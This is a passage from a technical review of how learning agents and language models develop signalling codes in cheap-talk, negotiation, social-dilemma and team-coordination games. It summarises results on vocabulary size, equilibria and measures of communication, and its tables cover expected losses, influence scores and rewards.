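| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 rising to 0.26 | 0.0033 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 |

The losses follow from the formula 1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3. The first term is the loss from having only n words, the same loss that appeared earlier for players with identical interests. The second is the additional loss from the bias, which makes the intervals unequal.

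The limit applies to the number of meanings, not the number of symbols. A fundraiser with a hundred words can still use them all, but at b = 0.1 each will mean either "small" or "large". Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) note in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* that an equilibrium exists for every number of meanings from one up to the maximum. A designer who supplies fewer symbols than the maximum therefore leaves the players with a coarser code, while extra symbols add nothing, at least in theory.

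### Sender and receiver want the same vocabulary

In this version of the game, the receiver and the biased sender both prefer detailed messages and do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals. The receiver's action always equals the average of the states that lead to the message, so its errors average out to zero, and the sender's expected loss is the receiver's expected loss plus b². Because b² is the same in every equilibrium, whatever reduces the receiver's loss reduces the sender's by the same amount.

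This holds only before the sender has seen the state. Chen and colleagues point out that some sender always likes babbling best. With b = 0.1, that sender is the fundraiser whose project needs 400,000. This fundraiser wants 500,000, which is what an uninformed foundation gives, but gets 650,000 under the two-word code.

The agreement also doesn't guarantee that the players reach the best equilibrium, because babbling is an equilibrium too. Chen and colleagues propose ruling out any equilibrium in which the sender with the lowest state would rather prove its state than follow the code. Under babbling, a fundraiser whose project needs nothing wants 100,000 but gets 500,000, and would rather admit the truth and get nothing. Under the two-word code, the same fundraiser gets 150,000, which is closer to 100,000 than nothing is, and so prefers to follow the code. In the standard version of the game,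 only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes this test. In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) also reach a single informative equilibrium, by having players who must use orderly strategies repeatedly switch to their best response.

### Two Q-learners and six states

Simple learners don't compute best responses, so they may not find these codes. Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, tested whether two Q-learners would. Earlier machine-learning experiments in which agents had conflicting interests had mostly failed to produce communication.

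The state is equally likely to be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The receiver has eleven actions, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In the main experiment the sender has six messages, one for each state. Like Bhatt and Buro's agents, the learners keep running estimates of payoffs. The sender keeps one for each message in each state, and the receiver keeps one for each action after each message. Each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way toward the latest payoff.

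The learners usually pick the option with the highest estimate but sometimes try others. A setting called the temperature controls how often they try others. It shrinks steadily, and after a million rounds it is below 1% of its starting value. Condorelli and Furlan stopped a run when neither learner's behaviour had changed by more than 0.1% for 10,000 rounds, which typically took less than a million rounds. They did 1,000 runs at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5.

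The learners have no memory of individual rounds, so they can't build trust or punish a lie. Condorelli and Furlan chose this to represent a large population of strangers who meet once.

All the runs in the main experiment converged, and most ended in an equilibrium. Those that didn't were clustered at a few levels of bias where the set of equilibria changes, and even there neither learner could have gained more than about 0.00085 on average by changing its behaviour.

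To see how good these equilibria were, we need the best one available at each level of bias. The six-state game has its own version of the 4b rule. Suppose k neighbouring states share one message and the next l states share another. The sender sticks to this code if

0.05 × (l − k − 2) ≤ b ≤ 0.05 × (l − k + 2).

If every state has its own message, then k = l = 1 and the code works up to b = 0.1. Above that, each group must be larger than the one below it, and the only way to split six states into three groups of increasing size is 1 + 2 + 3. Above b = 0.15, the groups must differ by at least two states, which leaves 2 + 4. Above b = 0.2, only 1 + 5 works, and above b = 0.3, only babbling does.

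| Bias | Best code with 6 or 9 messages | Receiver's loss | Best code with 3 messages | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | every state separate | 0 | 2 + 2 + 2 | 0.0100 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 1 + 2 + 3 | 0.0167 | 1 + 2 + 3 | 0.0167 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 2 + 4 | 0.0367 | 2 + 4 | 0.0367 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 1 + 5 | 0.0667 | 1 + 5 | 0.0667 |
| above 0.3 | all six together | 0.1167 | all six together | 0.1167 |

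The sender's loss is b² higher in every cell.

When the bias b was between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners ended up in either the best or the second-best equilibrium. Below 0.1 they did worse than they could have. They gave every state its own message only when the bias was close to zero, and used coarser codes as it grew. By about b = 0.05 they were already using 1 + 2 + 3, the code that is best above 0.1, although a perfect code was still an equilibrium.

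Condorelli and Furlan think the learners drop to a less informative code when the sender becomes nearly indifferent between the two. The numbers at b = 0.05 fit that explanation. A sender in state 0 wants the action 0.05. Under the perfect code, telling the truth gets it 0 and the next message up gets it 0.2, so its ideal is only 0.05 below 0.1, the point where it would start to prefer exaggerating. Under 1 + 2 + 3, every sender's ideal is at least 0.1 from such a point. While the learners are still exploring, the receiver's actions vary, so a code with wider margins is easier to keep. Runs with more exploration, in which the temperature fell more slowly, finished closer to the best equilibrium.

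Unlike the learning agents, human senders in laboratory experiments with this kind of game commonly reveal more than even the most informative equilibrium allows, as Condorelli and Furlan note.

### Three messages, or nine

Condorelli and Furlan then ran the same game with three messages and with nine, leaving the learning settings alone.

Nine messages made no noticeable difference to where the learners ended up. The sender learned to avoid the redundant messages, and the receiver's answers to them gave it no reason to use them again. Learning was slower, though, because the two tables had more entries to learn and each round updates only two of them. Together the tables have 17 entries per message, so 51 with three messages, 102 with six and 153 with nine.

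With three messages, the outcome depended on the bias. When the best equilibrium needed three messages or fewer, the learners behaved as they had with six, but their results were less noisy. When the best equilibrium needed more, they tended to settle on the most informative equilibrium that three messages allowed.

According to the table above, the cap can restrict learners only when the bias is below 0.1. In practice it restricted them over a narrower range, because learners with six messages used no more than three meanings once the bias reached about 0.05.

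Limiting learners to three messages may even have helped when the bias was between roughly 0.05 and 0.1. In that range, learners with six messages lost about 0.0167 using the 1 + 2 + 3 code, while the best three-message code, 2 + 2 + 2, loses 0.01. If the learners with three messages found that code, both sides did better than with six. But Condorelli and Furlan describe only a tendency, and the learners with six messages didn't use 2 + 2 + 2 even though they could have. Nobody has tested this directly.

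### What a cap costs when interests agree

The cap increases the loss most when b = 0, because then the players could use all six messages. Even then, the increase is surprisingly small. A receiver with no information does best by always choosing 0.5, for an expected loss of 7/60, or 0.1167. With two messages, one for the lower three states and one for the upper three, the receiver answers 0.2 or 0.8. It is exactly right a third of the time and off by 0.2 otherwise, so its expected loss is 0.0267. With three messages for two states each, it is always off by 0.1 and its loss is 0.01.

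| Messages | Best grouping of six states | Expected loss | Share of the possible gain | Share if only exact answers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.1167 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 3 + 3 | 0.0267 | 77% | 20% |
| 3 | 2 + 2 + 2 | 0.0100 | 91% | 40% |
| 4 | 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 | 0.0067 | 94% | 60% |
| 5 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 | 0.0033 | 97% | 80% |
| 6 | every state separate | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The last column is for a naming game like the one the urn learners played, in which a near miss earns nothing and every additional message adds the same benefit. Under squared loss, the first few messages provide nearly all the benefit because they remove the big errors, and halving the vocabulary loses 9% of it. Even if the learners missed the best three-message code and settled on 1 + 2 + 3, they would still get 86% of the benefit.

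At b = 0 the sender and receiver have identical payoffs, so each gains the same amount over babbling: 0.09 with two messages, 0.1067 with three and 0.1167 with six. A seventh, eighth or ninth message adds nothing for either player. With a positive bias the gains are smaller but still equal. At b = 0.12, for example, the best equilibrium is 1 + 2 + 3 whether the players have three, six or nine messages, and each gains 0.1 over babbling.

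The equal split depends on the receiver answering each message correctly, which it seems not to have done in one of Condorelli and Furlan's variants. This variant still had six messages, but low states were more common than high ones. The receiver did worse than it would have done by ignoring the sender, while the sender did better than under babbling. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but they suspect that the receiver sometimes had several equally good actions to choose from. The result suggests that the symmetry between the two sides is a property of equilibrium, and that a learning receiver can end up being exploited.

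### When the receiver always knows the current code

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied almost the same game in *The Algorithmic Advantage* and found that spare messages can keep learners from ever settling on a code, whereas the nine-message result suggests that spare messages are harmless.

Calvano and colleagues' sender is also a Q-learner, and it always has as many messages as there are states, 21 of each in the simulations. Their receiver knows the sender's current habits exactly, rather than learning by trial and error, and answers each message with the average of the states in which the sender uses it. They have in mind a platform such as Airbnb, whose algorithm suggests prices to hosts, and they assume that hosts work out what the suggestions mean faster than the algorithm changes them. They also prove that the results carry over to a receiver that learns, provided it learns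 much faster than the sender. Another difference is that their sender never stops experimenting, and in the simulations it picks a message at random once in a thousand rounds.

When the two sides have the same interests, learning works well but not perfectly. Babbling does not last here or among the urn learners, because small imbalances in the use of a message tend to grow. Calvano and colleagues prove that a code can last only if the states that share a message are neighbours, the middle state has a message to itself, and the sizes of adjacent groups differ by at most one.

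These conditions set a minimum for the players' welfare, which Calvano and colleagues measure as the share of the possible gain, as in the table above. With 21 states, the worst code that satisfies the conditions has groups of 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 states. Its loss is 0.0018, compared with 0.0917 for no information, so welfare is at least 98%. This minimum rises towards 100% as the number of states grows.

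The simulation results are consistent with this. The 1,000 runs that started from babbling ended between 98.0% and 99.5%. Runs that started from a perfect code ended between 98.5% and 99.7%, so the learners always lost some detail. The loss comes from the sender's experiments, which mean that any message might be an accident. The receiver allows for this by leaning slightly towards the middle, and the sender learns to compensate by exaggerating, which pushes the extreme states into shared groups.

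The 98% minimum is less impressive than it looks, because squared loss penalizes small errors lightly. The worst code has only nine meanings for 21 states. Players with just three messages could get 89% of the possible gain by splitting the states into three groups of seven.

The outcome is different when the adviser has a bias. Calvano and colleagues prove that if the bias b is above a small threshold, which is 0.025 for 21 states, the learner never settles on any Crawford–Sobel equilibrium. The proof relies on the spare messages, and the fundraiser's two-word code illustrates how.

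Suppose there is a third word, "medium", which the fundraiser uses only by accident. An accident can happen with any need, so the foundation learns nothing from the word and gives 500,000. A fundraiser who needs 400,000 wants exactly 500,000, and everyone with a need between 225,000 and 475,000 prefers it to both 150,000 and 650,000. When they start saying "medium", its meaning and the foundation's response change, and the old code breaks down. Calvano and colleagues show that using the third word as a synonym, evenly split with another word, is also unstable, because a slight difference in how the sender uses the two gives them different meanings, and learning then widens the difference.

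In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, every run with a bias of 0.1 or 0.2 ended in a cycle. The highest states shared one or more fixed messages. At any given moment, the sender told the states below them apart almost perfectly, but it kept switching each one to the message of a state above it. Eventually the sender stopped using the message for the lowest state, the receiver came to read that message as "no news", and the sender began using it for middling states. Calvano and colleagues call this pattern an escalator.

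The language never stops changing, but this receiver keeps up with it, and on average both players did better than in the best equilibrium of the static game. The sender's expected loss is still the receiver's plus b², so both losses fall by the same amount, which is a larger proportion of the receiver's loss.

Condorelli and Furlan's nine messages did not have this effect, most likely because their learners eventually stop experimenting. The receiver's response to an unused message then stays at whatever it last learned, and the code survives if no sender wants that response. Calvano and colleagues' receiver instead works out a new response to every message, and its response to an unused one is always the middle action, which some sender wants.

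Calvano and colleagues never vary the number of messages, so they don't explore what this implies for vocabulary size. Their proof of instability needs a message that is either unused or a synonym. With only two messages at b = 0.1, the two-word code would have neither, so the proof would no longer show that it is unstable. A tight cap might therefore produce a stable but less informative code. Both players would then be worse off, since the cycles give them higher payoffs than the best static equilibrium.

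Random errors in the channel can also make spare messages matter. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) changes the standard game so that a random message occasionally replaces the one sent. With b = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 in 126, it constructs an equilibrium with three intervals, where the game without errors allows only two. The sender reserves one message for states between 0.04 and 0.32 and another for states above 0.32. In the lowest 4% of states, it picks at random among all the rest. The receiver usually can't tell a garbled message from one sent in those lowest states, so it answers such messages with 0.1 instead of 0.02. The higher answer is closer to what the biased sender wants, which makes the third interval possible. The receiver's loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300 despite the errors. The improvement is small, but it depends on giving almost the whole vocabulary to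 a single meaning, so here the number of synonyms for each meaning affects the outcome.

Calvano and colleagues discuss the choice of vocabulary, but by this they mean which message stands for which state. Any shuffling of the messages works equally well for a receiver that knows the code, but real hosts would find it easier if a suggestion of 80 meant 80. In further simulations, they either penalized the sender slightly for departing from the natural meaning or added some naive receivers who took messages at face value. The learning followed the same patterns as before, and the sender came to use the natural meanings.

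## Games of conflict: ignored messages and useful one-bit signals

The fundraiser knew something the foundation didn't, and only the foundation acted. In many conflicts both sides act and both know the stakes, so each can reveal only what it is about to do. For example, two drivers might approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Each wants to go first but would rather go second than collide.

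### Two agents and a table of payoffs

In 2019 Lowe and colleagues tested whether learning agents would communicate when their interests conflict. They used matrix games, in which each player picks an action and a table gives each player's reward for every combination of actions. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

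Before the players acted, one of them, chosen at random, sent a symbol, and the other replied with a symbol of its own. Both players could see both reward tables. Each player had 2, 4 or 8 actions, and the vocabulary always had two more symbols than that (4, 6 or 10). The agents were neural networks that learned by REINFORCE, a policy gradient method.

At first the rewards were the same in every round, and the agents didn't learn to communicate. In the prisoner's dilemma, both defected and earned 1 each. In another game, where a couple want to go out together but prefer different events, they settled on one event without discussion. Adapting to a partner who always does the same thing is easier than learning a code to predict what that partner will do.

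Lowe and colleagues then drew new random rewards for every round, which made the partner harder to predict, and the agents seemed to start communicating. One agent's messages clearly showed its next action. The researchers measured this with speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own action. They used natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Speaker consistency was 0.19, 0.48 and 0.54 nats in the three sizes of game, and never above 0.02 for random messages.

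But the receivers were ignoring the messages. To show this, Lowe and colleagues defined a measure called the causal influence of communication. They held one game's reward tables fixed, gave the receiver each possible symbol in turn, and recorded how likely it was to choose each action. They then calculated the mutual information between symbol and action, weighting each symbol by how often the sender would use it, and averaged the result over many games. For example, if the sender uses two symbols equally often, and the receiver cooperates with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other, the influence is 0.37 nats. The influence is 0 if the symbol doesn't change the receiver's action probabilities.

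The calculation has to treat each game separately. Suppose one player always announces its action truthfully and the other always picks the best reply. Because the rewards are random, the best reply to the same announcement varies from game to game. Pooling the games therefore makes the announcement and the reply look unrelated, even though the second player uses the announcement every time.

The influence score was within 2% of its lowest possible value in 89.3% of the test games with two actions, 97.9% of those with four, and 99.9% of those with eight.

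### Scrambled messages

A second test showed that the messages did not affect learning either. Lowe and colleagues trained new agents but replaced every message with a random symbol before any agent saw it. An agent's messages could no longer affect its partner, so it gained nothing by making them meaningful. The new agents' messages still predicted their actions as well as the original agents' messages had, and the new agents earned the same reward.

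| | 2 actions, 4 symbols | 4 actions, 6 symbols | 8 actions, 10 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency, normal training | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Speaker consistency, scrambled messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Speaker consistency, separate networks | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Average reward, normal training | 1.43 | 1.63 | 1.12 |
| Average reward, scrambled messages | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.13 |

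The messages predicted the actions because of how the agents were designed. Each agent had one network with two outputs, one for the action and one for the message. To choose good actions, the shared layers had to group games by the action they called for. The message output used the same layers, so its symbols tended to follow the same grouping. The messages predicted the actions even when Lowe and colleagues left the message output untrained, with its random initial weights. When they gave each agent separate networks for messages and actions, the link almost disappeared, although a little remained in the game with four actions.

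An accidental signal could still have been useful to the receiver. To check, Lowe and colleagues trained extra networks to guess the opponent's action with and without the opponent's message. The message barely improved the guesses because the reward tables already contained the same information. These senders therefore had less new information to give than the senders in the naming games, which always had information the receiver lacked.

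Training can also push agents to use a channel. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Eccles and colleagues added biases towards positive signalling and positive listening, and their agents performed better with them.

### Why raw scores rise with the vocabulary

The lowest possible values of the influence scores that Lowe and colleagues published were 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303 for the three games. These are the natural logarithms of the vocabulary sizes (V), which were 4, 6 and 10. True mutual information would be 0 for a receiver that ignores every symbol. The calculation probably averaged over the symbols at a step where the formula adds them up, which would raise every score by exactly ln V.

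| | 2 actions, 4 symbols | 4 actions, 6 symbols | 8 actions, 10 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible score (ln V) | 1.386 | 1.792 | 2.303 |
| Average score | 1.408 | 1.797 | 2.303 |
| Average above the lowest | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Most that a message could add (ln of the number of actions) | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.079 |
| Margin allowed by the 2% rule | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.046 |

Influence falls to nothing as the vocabulary grows, even though the average scores rise. For example, with four symbols and two actions, a receiver that obeyed every message perfectly would score at most 1.386 + 0.693 = 2.079, while a receiver with ten symbols that ignored all of them would score 2.303.

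The percentages of ignored messages have a milder version of this problem. A margin of 2% of the lowest score is wider when the vocabulary is larger, so a game with ten symbols more easily counts as one where the messages were ignored. The averages are so close to the minimum that this doesn't change the conclusion.

Other measures change with V too. Speaker consistency nearly tripled between the smallest and the largest game, but it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, and as a share of that limit it was 29%, 37% and 26%. Context independence, which is highest when each meaning has exactly one symbol, fell from 0.41 to 0.18. It also fell for random messages, from 0.14 to 0.02, so some of the drop comes from having more symbols and actions. Speaker consistency therefore suggests that communication improved with a larger vocabulary, while context independence suggests that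 it got worse, in games where the messages had almost no effect on the receiver.

A fair comparison across vocabulary sizes subtracts the score of a receiver that ignores everything, then divides by the highest score any receiver could get. Reward is simpler to compare because its scale doesn't depend on the vocabulary size, V. Training one set of agents with real messages and another with scrambled ones shows how much the messages add to reward.

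Even with the scores corrected, this experiment can't isolate the effect of vocabulary size. The number of actions grew with the number of symbols, as did the networks, from 40 to 60 to 100 units. Influence may have fallen because of any of these changes.

### Haggling over fruit

Unlike the agents in Lowe and colleagues' games, agents in a negotiation have private information to share. In *Emergent communication through negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent privately valued each kind of item between 0 and 10 points. The agents took turns making proposals until one accepted the other's latest offer, and if time ran out, neither got anything.

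The agents could also send each other up to six symbols per turn from a vocabulary of 11. Each value was one of 11 numbers, so three symbols were enough to convey everything an agent privately knew.

Cao and colleagues trained selfish agents, which were rewarded only for their own items, and prosocial agents, which each received the pair's total reward. Some agents could see each other's proposals, some could only exchange symbols, some could do both and some could do neither. The table gives the pair's joint reward as a share of the maximum.

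| Channel | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Proposals only | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The symbols were useless to the selfish agents, and most of their messages repeated a single symbol. When Cao and colleagues trained a network to guess the agents' private values from the messages, it was right 21% of the time for the first agent and 25% for the second, compared with 20% by chance. The selfish agents did better when they could see each other's proposals, which are binding on the agent that makes them.

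One prosocial agent acted as the sender and the other as the receiver, even though the game gave them equal roles. The second agent to move described its values, which the network could predict correctly 81% of the time, and the first sent almost nothing.

In the main experiment, Cao and colleagues made the length of each negotiation random, because a known deadline lets one agent wait and make a lopsided final offer. Oddly, when they allowed the full ten turns every time, the selfish agents got 0.74 with symbols and only 0.23 with no channel. A channel can apparently change how selfish agents bargain, though this comparison doesn't show whether the symbols meant anything.

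Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge, and cited Crawford and Sobel in support. But in the Crawford–Sobel game, communication is impossible only when interests are far enough apart, and learners in that game kept a coarse code when the bias was moderate. Cao and colleagues also suggested that communication failed because their agents had no memory of earlier games and so couldn't punish a liar.

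*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) responded to the negative results with a sender–receiver game in which the amount of competition could vary. Agents using standard learning algorithms learned to communicate when their interests partly overlapped, and the closer their interests were, the more they communicated. This fits the fundraiser's case, where a smaller bias allows a finer code.

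Language models already share a language, so they don't have to invent a code, and they make much better use of cheap talk than Cao and colleagues' selfish agents. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models negotiated over several rounds, with or without free conversation. In competitive games, conversation raised their joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2%, but they still reached the best joint outcome in only 33.0% of rounds, up from 7.5% without conversation. This suggests that much of the selfish agents' difficulty was in giving the symbols any meaning, on top of their conflict of interest.

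### One signal or silence

In two 2026 models, competitors can benefit from a much smaller vocabulary, but they don't have to discover a code by reinforcement learning. Garrido-Merchán notes that game theorists ask which codes players would keep using once they adopted them, while reinforcement learning researchers ask whether learners would ever start using the channel.

*Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates 2,500 agents playing the donation game, a form of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that cooperates gives up an amount c so that its partner gains a larger amount b, and an agent that defects does nothing. Before playing, each agent either sends a signal or stays silent, so the vocabulary has two options.

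A strategy specifies whether to signal, what to do if the partner signals, and what to do if it doesn't, so there are eight strategies. Agents mostly copy neighbours that earn more, but with a small probability, called the exploration rate, they pick a strategy at random. The results therefore come from evolution by imitation, not from an equilibrium calculation or the kind of learning that Lowe and colleagues studied.

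Four strategies matter most:

- Silent defectors never signal and never cooperate.
- Conditional cooperators signal, and cooperate only with others that signal.
- Unconditional cooperators signal and cooperate with everyone.
- Specious cooperators stay silent, defect against agents that signal, and cooperate with silent ones.

Any strategy more complicated than always signalling and cooperating, or never doing either, incurs a reasoning cost. The table shows what each strategy earns per game if mutual cooperation is worth 1, c is 0.02 and the reasoning cost is 0.1. Song and colleagues used these values to show how strategies spread over time.

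| Earnings of | against silent defector | against conditional cooperator | against unconditional cooperator | against specious cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent defector | 0 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Conditional cooperator | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Unconditional cooperator | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Specious cooperator | −0.12 | −0.10 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

A lone conditional cooperator surrounded by silent defectors loses 0.4 over four games, and a neighbour that compares earnings with it has only a 2% chance of copying it. Two conditional cooperators side by side earn 0.6 each, and their neighbours copy them almost every time. The signal therefore works on a network where agents play only their neighbours. If everyone plays everyone, conditional cooperators do better than silent defectors only when they make up more than a tenth of the population, a share they rarely reach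 by chance. Song and colleagues found that cooperation failed completely in such a population when agents didn't explore.

Once conditional cooperators are common, however, unconditional cooperators do better because they avoid the payoff penalty for reasoning. Specious cooperators then exploit the unconditional cooperators, silent defectors exploit the specious cooperators, and the cycle starts again.

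The specious cooperators use the conditional cooperators' strategy with signal and silence swapped. Silence is their code for "I'm one of you", but the code fails because silent defectors send the same message without giving anything up.

The exploration rate sets the speed of the cycle. At very low rates the population stays stuck in defection for long periods, while at high rates random changes break up groups of cooperators before they can grow. Cooperation peaked at a rate of about one in a thousand on three kinds of network. On networks with a few very well-connected agents, cooperation was nearly perfect without exploration, and exploration only reduced it.

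The model extends the one in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025), which also let agents either send a single signal or stay silent. Song and colleagues leave open whether more signals would help. Additional signals might let cooperators abandon one that defectors have learned to fake, but they would also increase the number of strategies and make it less likely that two neighbours use the same code.

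In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), signals are costly to send, and how common they become depends on the cooperation they attract, not on cost alone. Cooperation was partial in the prisoner's dilemma and in the snowdrift game, where each player would prefer the other to do the work. It was nearly complete in the stag hunt, where cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too. The value of the same signal therefore depends heavily on the game.

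### "I found it"

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, studied two competing foragers and a single signal. The foragers start at one end of a line, where they know of a small reward worth 1 per step. The other end has a larger reward they haven't found yet. If both are at the same reward, they split it. A forager usually moves towards the best reward it knows of, but with probability ε, its exploration rate, it moves randomly.

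The foragers learn by trial and error which sites are valuable, but they don't learn how much to explore. Wolfe and Plotkin calculated each pair's expected earnings for every combination of exploration rates and looked for equilibria.

In one example, the larger reward is worth 2.1 and is four steps away. The best simple arrangement is for one forager to stay at the small reward while the other explores, which earns them 11,082 in total. Both exploring at a rate of 0.28 is also an equilibrium, but it earns only 9,357. When Wolfe and Plotkin let the foragers adjust their rates in small steps, 83% of starting points led to both exploring.

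Now suppose that a forager automatically signals when it finds the larger reward, and the other then switches to a second exploration rate. The only remaining equilibrium is for both to explore at a rate of 0.36 until one finds the larger reward, after which the other stays at the small reward. Together they earn 11,362, more than they could with any pair of fixed rates. Over all the cases Wolfe and Plotkin examined, the signal raised the earnings of the worst equilibrium by as much as 20.9%.

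The signal is so useful because of its timing. Before the discovery, both foragers have a reason to search. Afterwards, the forager that didn't find the larger reward would have to share it but could have the small one to itself. The signal doesn't convey the size of the new reward, and the forager that receives it doesn't need to know.

The signal can't help if the larger reward is too far away to be worth looking for, because then nobody explores enough to find it. It is also less useful when one forager would lose by switching to the better arrangement. Depending on how far ahead the foragers looked, the signal removed 45% to 100% of the bad equilibria where both would gain from switching, but only 8% to 29% of those where one would lose.

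The model also leaves out the main difficulty in Cao and colleagues' game, the conflict over whether to be truthful. A forager can't lie, because the signal goes out automatically. Wolfe and Plotkin note that the signal could simply be one forager seeing the other at the reward. If foragers could choose when to signal, one might claim a discovery early to keep its rival at home.

### Language models that may only send numbers

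Language models have already learned a great deal before they use any channel, so restricting their vocabulary has a different effect. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 in the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game, the stag hunt and a fourth game in which cooperation is always best. Each model played against a copy of itself, and prompts told each copy to be cooperative or selfish.

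In the main condition, each agent had to send exactly ten numbers of up to three digits, with no explanation and no agreed meaning. The agents used very little of this 1,000-number vocabulary. In games played once, the five most common numbers made up 65% to 100% of everything they sent, depending on the model and the game.

Most of the popular numbers came from the rewards. In the snowdrift game, GPT-4o's cooperative agent often sent ten 3s, the reward for mutual cooperation, and its selfish agent replied with ten 5s, the reward for leaving the work to the other agent. But sending a number didn't commit an agent to the matching action. In the stag hunt, the cooperative agent sent 4s and received 3s in 18 of 50 games, then cooperated in nine of them and defected in the other nine.

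Buscemi and colleagues also ran the games with hexadecimal numbers (digits 0 to 9 and letters A to F), in which three digits allow 4,096 values. All four models spread their messages over more symbols. The change was largest for GPT-4o, whose five most common symbols fell from over 90% of its output to between 6% and 18%. The reward values are just as easy to write in hexadecimal, so the unfamiliar format probably contributed more to the change than the extra symbols did.

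Buscemi and colleagues compared how varied the messages were by dividing each entropy by its maximum possible value. Lowe and colleagues' influence scores needed the same kind of correction. Messages meant as communication were always less random than numbers from a random number generator. Even when the models were asked only for random numbers, their output had some structure.

Buscemi and colleagues tested whether an agent's action depended on the most common number in the message it received. In games played once, they found a significant link in 21 of 60 combinations of model, game, personalities and number format. When a random number generator supplied the messages instead, they found a link in none of 53 combinations. At their significance threshold, about three links in 60 would appear by chance.

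Numbers that the models produced as "random" showed a link in 23 of 57 combinations, about as often as the deliberate messages. In ten-round games, deliberate messages showed a link more often, in 29 of 69 combinations compared with 12 of 63 for the "random" numbers.

These links are weaker evidence than Lowe and colleagues' test, because Buscemi and colleagues didn't swap the messages and check whether the actions changed. The second agent saw the first agent's message before writing its own, and both saw the whole exchange before acting. If the first agent sent 4s, the second might copy them, and the first might then act on its own 4s. Its action would be linked to the message it received even if it ignored that message. Changing only the reply the first agent received would show whether the reply affected its action.

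The effects on cooperation varied too much between models to support a general rule. Selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 agents cooperated 53% of the time in the one-round prisoner's dilemma when they exchanged decimal numbers, and 2% of the time when they exchanged ordinary sentences. In the ten-round version, selfish DeepSeek-V3 agents cooperated in 96% of final-round choices with numbers and 18% with sentences. For selfish GPT-4o pairs in the one-round version, sentences raised cooperation from 0% without messages to 14%.

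Even meaningless messages could reduce cooperation. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperative Mistral Large agents cooperated only 59% of the time when a random number generator produced the numbers in the messages, compared with 95% in the other conditions.

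## Teams that must act together: levers, pursuit, walking and foraging

Unlike many agents in a conflict, teammates with one shared reward have no reason to mislead each other or ignore what they hear. But they must move through a world that changes as they act, each sees only part of the scene, and several may send messages at once. They can coordinate without symbols, through fixed habits or by watching each other, so the best measure of a vocabulary is the welfare gain over a similar team that can't send messages.

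*Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) is an early comparison of channel sizes in such teams. The agents all run copies of one neural network. At each step, every agent broadcasts one message and receives a weighted average of its teammates' messages. The network learns these weights, called attention, so an agent can give some teammates' messages more weight than others. The paper presents the returns as bar charts, which show the ranking of the channels more clearly than the exact gaps between them.

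### Five agents and five levers

In the Pulling Levers game, five agents chosen at random from a pool of 20 face five levers. Each agent knows only its own number. After one exchange of messages, all five simultaneously pull a lever, and the reward is the share of levers that at least one agent pulled. If they choose at random, each lever goes unpulled with probability (4/5)^5, so the expected reward is 1 − (4/5)^5 ≈ 0.67.

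A silent team could do slightly better than random if each participant always pulled the same lever. With 20 participants, four assigned to each lever, a lever goes unpulled only when none of its four participants is drawn. This happens 28% of the time, so the expected reward is 0.72. With 100 participants split evenly among the levers, the expected reward is 0.68. The silent teams in the experiment scored close to random.

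Agents can solve the lever game completely by sending messages, and ten symbols is the minimum for 20 agents. The agents are paired, and each pair shares a symbol. Everyone hears the five symbols sent and puts them in a fixed order. If both members of a pair are present, their symbol appears twice, and the one with the lower number goes first. Each agent then knows its place in the order and pulls the matching lever. With nine symbols, at least three agents would share one, and when two of the three were present, they couldn't always work out who goes first. By the same reasoning, 100 agents need 50 symbols.

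The trained teams' returns generally kept rising with the number of possible messages well past that point, and the best discrete channel had more than four billion. Teams that sent continuous messages (lists of numbers instead of symbols) did better still. But when each message was a single symbol from a list, returns fell once the list grew beyond 128 symbols. Results with 100 participants followed the same trend.

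Large vocabularies probably help here, as spare symbols do in naming games, because even a random code often works. If five participants were each given a random symbol, all five symbols would be different 50% of the time with a vocabulary of 16 and 92% of the time with a vocabulary of 128. The agents would then only have to learn to interpret the symbols.

### Sixteen symbols, encoded in two ways

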